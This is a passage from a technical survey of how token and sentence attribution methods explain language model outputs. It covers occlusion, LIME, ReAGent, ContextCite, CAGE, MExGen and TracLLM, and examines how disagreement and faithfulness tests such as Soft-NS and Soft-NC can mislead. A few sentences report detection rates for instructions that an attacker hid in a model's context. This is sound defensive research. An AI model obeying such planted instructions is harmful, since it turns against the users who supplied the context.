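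Krishna and colleagues had found almost the opposite with a small recurrent network that sorts news items by topic. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while those of KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random subsets of the input, were between 0.2 and 0.4. They concluded that LIME agreed most with the other methods. A method's agreement with others therefore depends on the model, the task and which methods the study compares, so neither result shows how LIME behaves in general.

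A method with no settings would remove some of these differences. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) propose a score without adjustable parameters, which they say makes it less sensitive to users' arbitrary choices. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's response given the full prompt and its probability given the prompt with one token left unspecified. They calculate the second probability by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, with weights derived from the explained model's own probabilities using Bayes' rule.

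Like occlusion, this score would give A and B zero in the redundant model, because leaving either one open doesn't matter as long as the other is present. In the joint model, A would score ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, if the alternatives to A carry no cue. Removing the settings makes the results easier to reproduce, but someone still has to decide whether to judge tokens one at a time.

### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

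Two methods can rank the same tokens differently and both be right. In the redundant model, occlusion correctly shows that removing A alone changes nothing, and LIME correctly shows that A makes a difference on average when B is sometimes missing. The methods contradict each other only if they are meant to measure the same thing. A method can also measure its own quantity inaccurately, for instance if LIME uses too few masked texts or if ReAGent stops too early because its random starting scores happen to meet its stopping condition.

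Krishna and colleagues see disagreement as a more serious practical problem. Of their 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. On the news classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, meaning fewer than one in ten of those words had the same position in both lists.

Random error is unlikely to explain this result, because the sampling methods either ran until their scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. However, rank agreement is a harsh measure for a list of this length. If one method puts an extra word at the top and the rest move down one place, rank agreement drops to zero even though 10 of the 11 words are the same.

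They also found similar or stronger disagreement for a neural network than for logistic regression on two tables of personal data. They explain this by noting that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may make different errors. The toy models suggest that interactions between tokens may also contribute. If each token added a fixed amount to the probability, occlusion and LIME would give identical scores. The more the tokens interact, the more the two methods diverge, even if neither makes a mistake. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no independent record of which features the models used.

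In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In half of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly disagreed, and in another 18% they said that the explanations disagreed completely. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such disagreements, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or admitted they didn't know. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements that involved it, but a preference for a familiar method isn't evidence that its scores are accurate.

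**Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either.** Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this inside GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then scored the features with three attribution methods: Shapley values (SHAP), integrated gradients and gradient × input.

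To measure the features' real effects directly, they increased the value of one feature at a time and recorded how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

For the classifier with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
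|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two figures for size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So even a method that gives some information about which features matter may not show which way they push the output.

The linear classifier shows this even more clearly. The three methods are mathematically identical for it and so agree perfectly, but their scores correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 and with their direction at −0.05. The classifier's raw weights did much better on direction, at 0.41. A vote among the four scores would have favored the three that were worse on direction.

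One reason for the weak correlations is that the scores explain the sentiment classifiers, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output, so a score could be accurate about the classifier and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know about the language model. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task, and it doesn't test any of the four methods for input tokens. But its main conclusion, that agreement is no substitute for a causal test, doesn't depend on these details. In the toy models, value zeroing and LIME with *q* = 0.5 both give A the same score whether the cues are redundant or joint, so they agree with each other but both miss the difference.

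Developers can also control how much explanation methods disagree about a model by including agreement in its training objective (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). This might work by making the model simpler, in which case the explanations may also become more accurate. But agreement alone would not show that they are more accurate, because the model was trained to produce it.

In their study of GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested edits with a known effect. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose values had changed with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.50 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect, and they warn against treating a failed removal test as proof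 that no feature carries the effect. A zero occlusion score calls for similar caution, because removing a token can leave the output unchanged when another token provides the same cue.

Redundant cues may have no correct ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. In the redundant model, for example, A and B have exactly the same role, so an accurate explanation would score them equally, and putting either one first is arbitrary.

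The paper also tests for this instability in language models by ranking the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they receive. Across ten copies of a model with slightly altered weights, 88% of adjacent token pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Across copies that differed in their fine-tuning, the share was only 14.5%. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence, not an extension of its theorem, and attention weights are a poor guide to importance. Still, neighbouring words such as "very" and "good" often carry related information, and a small difference in their scores is weak evidence that one mattered more.

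## How are token scores turned into an explanation of a whole answer, and at what cost?

Each score described so far explains one generated token, but a user usually wants to know which parts of the prompt mattered to a whole answer or to one sentence of it. The simplest approach is to score the inputs for each generated token and add up the scores, but the sum has a clear meaning only for some kinds of score.

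### Scoring a fixed answer

As with LIME, the answer has to stay fixed while the prompt changes, so the software uses teacher forcing. It appends the original answer to the changed prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each answer token, given the changed prompt and the answer tokens before it. The name comes from training, where a model predicts each word of a text from the correct earlier words instead of its own guesses.

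Because log-probabilities add up over the answer, the effect of blanking input token *i* on an answer of *m* tokens is

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_{i\to b})=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x_{i\to b},y_{<t})\bigr]$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the answer tokens before *y<sub>t</sub>*. Suppose a model continues "The highest peak in Japan is" with the two tokens "Mount" and "Fuji", with these invented probabilities:

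| Prompt | "Mount" | "Fuji" after "Mount" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| "Japan" blanked | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| "highest" blanked | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The next table adds up the falls for the two tokens and compares the sum with the fall for the whole answer:

| Blanked word and measure | "Mount" | "Fuji" | Sum | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan", log-probability | 0.29 | 3.40 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
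| "Japan", probability | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| "highest", log-probability | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| "highest", absolute log-probability | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |

Only signed changes in log-probability add up to the change for the whole answer. The falls in probability for "Japan" add up to 1.07, but a probability can't fall by more than 1. Adding absolute values gives "highest" a score of 0.36, even though blanking it doesn't change the answer's probability. Inseq's occlusion code takes absolute values at each step, so adding up its scores causes the same error even if the user switches to log-probability.

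LIME's scores also add up if the fit uses log-probabilities, the same masks for every answer token, and either ordinary least squares or ridge regression. They don't add up with the lasso, because it may keep different words for different tokens. Value zeroing's scores are distances between vectors, so their sum over the answer positions doesn't correspond to a change in the answer's probability.

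### When every generated token gets the same weight

ReAGent's scores add up to one for each generated token, so summing them over an answer gives every generated token the same influence on the total, including any that the prompt hardly affected.

Suppose the model adds a full stop after "Fuji". Blanking "Japan" lowers the log-probability of "Fuji" by 3.40 and that of the full stop by 0.01, while blanking "peak" lowers them by 0.20 and 0.03. Summed over both tokens, blanking "Japan" has about 15 times the effect of blanking "peak" (3.41 against 0.23).

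Scaling the scores to add up to one at each step gives "Japan" 0.94 for "Fuji" and 0.25 for the full stop, and gives "peak" 0.06 and 0.75. The totals are 1.19 and 0.81, so "Japan" now seems only about one and a half times as important as "peak". Most of the score for "peak" comes from a full stop that the model would have written anyway.

One remedy is to weight each step by how much the prompt mattered there. A rough weight would be the drop in that step's token log-probability when the prompt is removed, which one extra run on the answer alone would give for every step.

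For each token the model generates, ReAGent's scores also sum to one across all the tokens in the context, including those the model has already written. Showing only the prompt's scores leaves out the scores of the earlier output, which may be a large part of the total in a long answer.

### Influence that passes through the answer

Teacher forcing can hide a prompt word's influence if that word shaped an earlier part of the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that mentions someone's year of birth, followed by the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the year from the context may hardly change the probability of "34", because "1990" is still in the fixed answer. The score correctly measures the direct effect, but a reader who wants to know where "34" came from would miss the source.

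This mainly affects explanations of part of an answer. A score for the whole answer still includes the context's effect on "1990", but not its further effect on "34".

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It can use occlusion, ReAGent or any other method that scores all the earlier tokens, and works as follows:

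1. It scores each generated token or sentence against everything before it, including the earlier parts of the answer.
2. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that they add up to one.
3. It treats the results as links in a graph, multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the chosen part of the answer, and adds up the paths.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Maria was born in 1990" and "It is now 2024", and the answer is "She was born in 1990. She is 34 years old." The scaled scores might be:

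| Answer sentence | Birth sentence | Date sentence | First answer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1990. | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| She is 34 years old. | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Looking only at the direct scores for the second answer sentence, the date seems three times as important as the birth. CAGE adds the path through the first answer sentence. The birth sentence then scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the date sentence scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If *A* is the whole table of scaled scores, the calculation for every part of the answer at once is

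$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because influence only runs forward through the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with five scoring methods that included ReAGent and sentence-level occlusion. One of the three tasks used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. The model reasoned step by step, and the methods had to explain its final sentence. The researchers measured the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With four relevant sentences, that range was 12.5% to 37.5% of the total.

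CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.47 with ReAGent and from 0.26 to 0.44 with occlusion, so more than half of the relevant sentences were still outside the range. Part of the gain may come from the measure itself, which is higher when scores are evenly spread. Combining several rows of the table tends to spread them.

Another test removed prompt sentences in order of score and tracked how fast the probability of the output fell. CAGE beat adding up the direct scores in all 120 comparisons across the three tasks, but the average gains were smaller, at 11% to 16%. If the test scores the whole response, including the reasoning, it naturally favors a method that gives credit for the intermediate steps.

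Like rollout, CAGE assumes that influence is passed on in fixed proportions. In one task, the model had to list some of the facts in its prompt. CAGE scored a fact that the model had already listed as an influence on later items. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of which facts it had used. But the later items might depend on the earlier item only for their format, and CAGE would still pass that influence back to the content of the fact.

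The scaling also gives the prompt all the credit, even when the model answers from what it learned in training, because CAGE's scores for the prompt always add up to one. Walker and Ewetz defend the scaling because the numbers can otherwise explode or cancel out, and they report that removing it consistently makes the results worse. In their own figures, however, removing it gave a slightly better result for a mix of attention and gradients on Qwen 3 8B (0.346 against 0.351, where lower is better), though a gap this small could be noise.

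### Scoring sentences with ContextCite

For a long document, scoring sentences or passages instead of tokens produces fewer scores and usually takes fewer runs. ContextCite scores sentences with a version of LIME. It keeps or removes each sentence of the context with equal probability and fits the surrogate with the lasso.

Unlike standard LIME, ContextCite gives every masked context the same weight in the fit. It also fits the surrogate to the logit of the answer's probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. For "Mount Fuji", blanking "Japan" lowers the logit by 4.94 and the log-probability by 3.69. Unlike log-probability scores, the logit scores for the two tokens don't add up exactly to the score for the whole answer. The difference hardly matters for a long answer, because its total probability is usually tiny, which makes the logit and log-probability almost identical.

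ContextCite explains one statement within an answer using the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it. The masked runs already give the probability of every answer token, so a user can explain a second statement without running the model again.

In one example, 32 masked contexts were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but the lasso can if most of them are zero. The theory Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite implies that the number of runs needed grows with *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number that matter. If *k* stays the same, a document of 196 sentences would need only about 15% more runs than one of 98.

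Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, mainly with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Removing one sentence at a time is by definition the best way to find the single most important sentence, because it measures the effect of each removal directly, but it needs a run for every sentence.

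On a reading task, ContextCite's scores for single words matched or beat the alternatives but predicted the effects of random removals less well than its sentence scores had. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do. Thirty-two runs may therefore be far too few for token scores.

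The ContextCite paper also uses the scores to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in the context. The main text reports that the method ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, but the appendix gives 85% and 90% for two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was about 99%.

A sentence can support the answer and still get a low score, because the model may have learned the fact during training. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of others. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, and they suggest testing it on masked contexts that were not used to fit it.

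### From sentences down to words with MExGen

A sentence may be too large a unit to score if only one name in it mattered. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which scores large units first, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words and scores these smaller units. The rest of the text keeps its sentence scores.

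For an article with 25 sentences of 20 words each, removing every word in turn would take 500 runs, while removing every sentence in turn would take 25. If MExGen then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into words, it has 60 words and 22 sentences to score, which takes another 82 runs and brings the total to 107. However, if two sentences are redundant, both may score too low for MExGen to split them.

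Besides removing units one at a time, MExGen can use a version of Shapley values or a modified LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME draws a fixed number of masked texts per unit, such as five or ten, while standard LIME draws thousands in total. C-LIME also removes only a few units at once, which keeps the masked texts closer to the original.

When the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new answer for each changed prompt and then scores that answer's similarity to the original. The score reflects changes in wording as well as content. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the model is asked where Beyoncé was born, and its original answer, "She was born and raised in Houston", scores 1.0. "Not in the context" scores 0.01, which makes sense, but "She was born in Houston" scores only 0.4, although it answers the question equally well.

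Text-only scores can't simply replace probabilities. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small model, the rankings from five text-only measures correlated at 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors, came closest on this task, but they recommend log-probability when it is available.

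One test of MExGen removed the top-scoring 20% of each text's tokens and measured how much the output changed. MExGen with C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, a standard Shapley method for long texts, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 56.4 to 38.5, for Llama-3-8B on short reading passages. Removing one unit at a time scored 54.9 there and was usually close behind the best method, so more elaborate sampling added only a little.

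Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who preferred explanations based on BERTScore to those based on log-probability by 64% to 31%. This is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Participants in another user study found explanations made with *CafGa* (2025), a tool for customising attributions, more useful than MExGen's automatic ones.

### Searching very long contexts

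*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search for contexts of thousands of words. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores the groups, keeps the best *K* and splits each in half. It repeats this until each remaining group holds one passage. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

In one test, the researchers planted the same malicious instruction five times in each document and asked each method to find the passages that contained it. With Llama-3.1-8B on documents averaging about 11,000 words, 94% of the passages that TracLLM picked were correct. The figure was 72% for ContextCite with 500 masked contexts and 17% for removing one passage at a time. The last figure is low because the planted copies are redundant cues, so removing one passage leaves other copies in place.

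However, giving the model each passage on its own also reached 94% and took about 4 seconds per document, compared with 404 for TracLLM. This works because any one of the planted passages is enough to produce the answer. It should fail when the model has to combine several passages.

### How many runs each method needs

Suppose the prompt has *n* tokens and the answer has *m*, and we want to score every generated token against all the tokens before it. A separate calculation for each generated token would need *n* occlusion runs for the first one, *n* + 1 for the second and so on:

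$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}(n+t-1)=mn+\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

For the earlier example of a 36-token prompt and a 50-token answer, this comes to 3,025 runs. But a single run over the finished text gives the probabilities at all the answer positions, so blanking "Japan" once shows its effect on every token of the answer. The results are the same as from separate runs, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions in a text generator. Each token is blanked once, except the last, which has nothing after it, so the total falls to *n* + *m* − 1, or 85.

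| Method | Separate runs for each answer token | One pass over the whole answer | With *n* = 36 and *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | *mn* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | *n* + *m* − 1 | 3,025 or 85 |
| LIME with *N* masked texts | *mN* | *N* | 250,000 or 5,000, for *N* = 5,000 |
| Value zeroing | *mn* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | *n* + *m* − 1 | The equivalent of 3,025 or 85 |
| ReAGent with *R* rounds | 2*mR* | Not possible as published | 10,800 to 36,400 |

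The table leaves out the runs on the original text, which add little to the total. If we only need the prompt's scores, the one-pass figure for occlusion falls to *n*, or 36. CAGE also needs the scores of the generated tokens, so with occlusion it uses all 85 runs. The calculation on the graph takes almost no compute by comparison.

LIME can use the same *N* runs to fit a separate surrogate for each answer token. The computation required therefore depends on how many masked texts LIME needs for stable scores. ContextCite used 32 to score sentences, while the pathology reports described earlier needed about 50,000.

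The figure for value zeroing is for software that reruns only the layer it is testing. A 32-layer model would then need 85 × 32 = 2,720 single-layer calculations, about as much work as 85 full runs. Rerunning the whole model for each token and layer would take 2,720 full runs. Scoring each head separately would multiply the work again.

ReAGent's range of runs is based on the averages Zhao and Shan found for their six models, 108 to 364 rounds per loop, with two runs in each round. It counts one loop per answer token. Zhao and Shan recommend repeating each loop three times, which raises the range to between 32,400 and 109,200 runs, not counting RoBERTa's own runs.

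Some of this computation could be avoided. ReAGent chooses which tokens to replace regardless of their scores, so all the answer tokens could share the same changed prompts and the model runs for the updates. The stopping test is harder to share because it depends on each answer token's scores. Replacing it with a fixed number of rounds would bring the computation close to LIME's, but the method would no longer be the published one.

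The number of runs is only a rough guide to computing time, because runs on longer texts take longer. A teacher-forced run processes all the answer tokens together, while generating the answer takes one step per token. The runs for occlusion and LIME are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Blanking a token doesn't change the vectors of earlier tokens, so reusing those vectors would roughly halve the work for occlusion in the example.

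### What access each method needs

Value zeroing requires the model's weights and software that can change a value vector during a run, so it can't be used on models that are available only through a company's interface.

Occlusion, LIME and ReAGent don't need the model's weights, but their standard forms need the probability the model gives a chosen token after the prompt is changed. ReAGent also has to check whether that token is among the model's top three predictions.

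Many interfaces don't provide the log-probabilities that some explanation methods need. In 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues wrote that proprietary models commonly return only text. They also received only text when they ran Llama-3 and Flan-UL2 through an IBM interface, and they could not reliably obtain log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3. A service may therefore not provide log-probabilities even when the model's weights are public.

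An interface may also return probabilities only for the text the model has just generated, which isn't enough for teacher forcing. After a changed prompt, the model may write "Everest" instead of "Fuji", but the user still needs the probability of "Fuji". A list of the most likely alternatives helps if "Fuji" is on it. If it isn't, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

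For later tokens, the user would have to send the original answer up to that point and have the model continue it, if the interface allows that. Each call then gives the probability of only one answer token, so scoring the 36 prompt tokens for a 50-token answer would take 1,800 calls instead of 36.

When only the text is available, the remaining option is to compare newly written answers with the original, as MExGen does. Wang and colleagues adapt TracLLM in a similar way, using BLEU for the comparison. Every changed prompt requires a complete new answer, which usually takes more computation than scoring a fixed one. If the software picks tokens at random, two answers to the same prompt can differ. It therefore helps to run the unchanged prompt several times first, to see how much the similarity score varies when nothing has been removed.

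## Which method is most faithful in published tests?

Published tests don't produce a single ranking of the four methods, partly because the larger studies each include only two of them. Zhao and Shan compare ReAGent with LIME; *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compares occlusion with LIME; and Huang and Chan compare value zeroing with ReAGent. All three studies rely mainly on two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, so their results depend heavily on what scores well on them.

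### Masking words in proportion to their scores

Ordinary sufficiency keeps only a fixed set of top-scoring tokens, and ordinary comprehensiveness removes them, regardless of how large each score is. Soft-NS and Soft-NC (normalised soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness) use every token's score as a probability, so scores must lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each number in a token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC sets each number to zero with that probability. If "Japan" scores 0.8, its embedding keeps about 80% of its numbers under Soft-NS and about 20% under Soft-NC.

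Huang and Chan define the mask differently. They make one random draw per token, so "Japan" either stays whole or disappears. Although their tests have the same names, results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Both versions compare the model's next-token distributions before and after masking. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

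$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_{w}\left(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{q_w}\right)^2}$$

Write *H*<sub>0</sub> for the distance between the original distribution and the one the model produces when every embedding is zero. The measures are then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

A higher value is better for both. In this example with invented probabilities, "other" stands for the rest of the vocabulary, treated as one token:

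| Input | "Tokyo" | "Paris" | Other | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| High-scoring tokens mostly kept | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| High-scoring tokens mostly removed | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| All zeros | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Soft-NS is (0.66 − 0.16) / 0.66 = 0.76, and Soft-NC is 0.39 / 0.66, or about 0.60.

Zhao and Shan compared whole distributions because masking often removed nearly all of a single token's probability, whichever tokens a method had scored highly. But their tests therefore also count changes in the probabilities of other tokens, which a score for one target token ignores. Suppose that masking a word leaves the target token, "Tokyo", at 0.50 and lowers "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.10. The Hellinger distance is 0.21, which gives a Soft-NC of 0.32, although an occlusion score for "Tokyo" would correctly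 be zero. Value zeroing may suit these tests better in this respect, since its scores don't depend on the target token either.

### ReAGent against LIME

Zhao and Shan tested three GPT models and three of Meta's OPT models. The six models have between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The prompts came from three datasets. LongRA contains prompts like the Tokyo one, TellMeWhy contains questions about short stories, and WikiBio provides the start of a biography for the model to continue. For LongRA, they tested only the prediction of the target word. For the other two datasets, they tested every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

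The figures below are averages over the six models, again as log ratios to the result for random scores:

| Measure and dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | ReAGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC, LongRA | 0.41 | 1.87 | 5.40 |
| Soft-NC, TellMeWhy | 0.25 | 1.54 | 4.50 |
| Soft-NC, WikiBio | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Soft-NS, LongRA | −0.01 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| Soft-NS, TellMeWhy | −0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
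| Soft-NS, WikiBio | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.09 |

ReAGent has the highest average in every row, but its lead over LIME ranges from very large to about 8% (1.98 against 1.91, assuming natural logarithms). The study didn't include occlusion or value zeroing.

Some individual results also go against the averages. With the smallest GPT model on WikiBio, LIME beat ReAGent 3.58 to 1.11 on Soft-NC and 0.87 to 0.08 on Soft-NS. The ReAGent paper's abstract calls the method consistently more faithful, but the results section says it won more than half of the individual comparisons, which seems the fairer description.

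LIME's results depended heavily on the model family. Averaged over the datasets, its Soft-NC was between 2.09 and 3.47 on the three GPT models but about −1.5 on the two larger OPT models, which means roughly a quarter of what random scores achieved. Zhao and Shan suggest that the two families differ internally. The software could also be responsible, for example if it uses a blank that disturbs one family more than the other. Either way, LIME's average over the six models is a poor guide to how it performs on any one of them.

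**Sharp scores have an advantage.** ReAGent's log ratio of 5.40 on LongRA means that its Soft-NC was about 220 times that of random scores. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the random scores must typically have changed the output by less than 0.005. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would remove about half of the prompt and should have a far larger effect. The study's random scores were therefore probably much smaller, as they would be if they added up to one, like ReAGent's.

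If the scores for a 36-token prompt add up to 1, their average is 0.028. When they are spread evenly, Soft-NC removes about 3% of the numbers in each embedding, which may barely change the model's output. If a method gives "Japan" a score of 0.95, Soft-NC removes nearly all of that word's embedding. Soft-NC therefore rewards a method for concentrating its scores as well as for choosing the right tokens. ReAGent's scores become more concentrated the longer its loop runs, even if their ranking doesn't improve.

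Another test in the same study suggests that this effect is large. For each LongRA prompt, Zhao and Shan took the top tokens from each method, using as many as the greedy search of Vafa and colleagues had needed. They then checked whether these included the key word, such as "Japan", and left out the irrelevant sentence. The figures are for the smallest GPT model:

| Method | Sets with the key word | Sets without irrelevant words | Soft-NC on LongRA |
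|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% | 4.01 |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 94% | 71% | −0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 50% | 1.83 |

ReAGent and attention did equally well at choosing tokens, but ReAGent's Soft-NC was about 70 times higher. The token test doesn't measure how high the key word ranks within the set, but ranking alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. LIME wasn't part of this test.

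### Did RoBERTa's replacements make ReAGent more faithful?

The ReAGent paper's appendix compares RoBERTa's predictions with two other kinds of replacement: random words from the vocabulary, and random words of the same part of speech as the original. Averaging its figures over the six models gives:

| Replacement | Rounds before stopping | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's predictions | about 250 | 1.39 | 4.23 |
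| Random words | about 4,100 | 1.30 | 6.92 |
| Random words, same part of speech | about 2,300 | 1.32 | 3.07 |

Zhao and Shan describe the two alternatives to RoBERTa as performing poorly, but random words had the highest Soft-NC on all six models and beat RoBERTa on Soft-NS for four of them. RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed, since the loop needed about one sixteenth as many rounds as it did with random words.

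The extra rounds may have helped random words by making the scores sharper. This can't be the whole explanation, because words of the same part of speech also needed many rounds and did worse than RoBERTa on Soft-NC for five of the six models. Running all three versions for the same number of rounds could separate the effects. The existing comparison does not support the idea that plausible replacements produce more faithful scores.

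### Occlusion against LIME

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues propose Noiser, which resembles occlusion but adds random noise to a token's embedding instead of blanking it out. For each token, Noiser searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and records how far the target's probability falls. The aim is to disturb the input as little as possible while still finding the tokens that matter.

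The study covers six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Besides LongRA and WikiBio, it uses Known, a set of simple facts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "basketball". The score is the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC, again as a log ratio to random scores. The averages were:

| Dataset | LIME | Occlusion | Noiser |
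|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.81 |
| LongRA | 0.48 | 3.01 | 5.07 |
| WikiBio | 1.54 | 3.67 | 5.58 |

Occlusion beat LIME on every model for LongRA and WikiBio, and on four of the six models for Known. It was also the best of the nine existing methods on LongRA and WikiBio. On Known, it did worse than several gradient-based methods, the best of which scored 0.59.

Some of the LongRA figures are probably wrong. Eight of the nine existing methods have the same results, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, which looks like a copying error. Without the two Gemma models, occlusion averages 2.79 and LIME 0.80, so the error doesn't explain occlusion's lead.

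Both this study and the ReAGent study ran LIME through Inseq, which adapts Captum's version. If they used Captum's default of 50 masked texts, LIME's scores would contain a lot of random error, and it might have done better with more samples. Occlusion avoids this error because it doesn't sample masked texts at random. Inseq's use of absolute values may even suit these tests, because the Hellinger distance counts a rise in the probability of "Tokyo" as well as a fall.

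Noiser's large lead over occlusion is harder to interpret. Both methods disturb one token at a time and measure the fall in probability, so the gain must come mostly from using noise instead of a special token. But the test also alters numbers inside the embeddings, so it resembles Noiser more than occlusion. The two measures are also added together, and the total doesn't show whether a method did well on one and badly on the other.

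Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add a test called answerability. They give the top-scoring half of the prompt's words to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and ask it to predict the original completion. They say this measures plausibility, which seems right. If the larger model can predict "basketball" from "LeBron", "plays" and "sport", those words are informative, but the smaller model might have used "James" instead.

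### When random scores beat real ones

Soft-NS is biased toward high scores as well as sharp ones. A method with higher scores keeps more of the prompt, which helps the model reproduce its original output whether or not the method picked the right words.

Huang and Chan demonstrate this in the first version of their paper, using film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper also introduces a new method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. Some of the results were:

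| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, apparently because they kept 80 words on average, while none of those methods kept more than 21. Value zeroing kept the fewest words and came last.

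The same comparison lists a Soft-NC of 0.005 for random scores, which doesn't fit the definition. If random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, keeping each word with probability *s* and removing it with probability *s* both leave a random half of the text. The two masked texts should therefore be about equally far from the original, so Soft-NS and Soft-NC should add up to at least 1. The published figures add up to 0.137, so at least one of them must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

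**The correction.** To compare methods fairly, Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. They raise each score to a power *α*, chosen so that the average reaches a target *π*:

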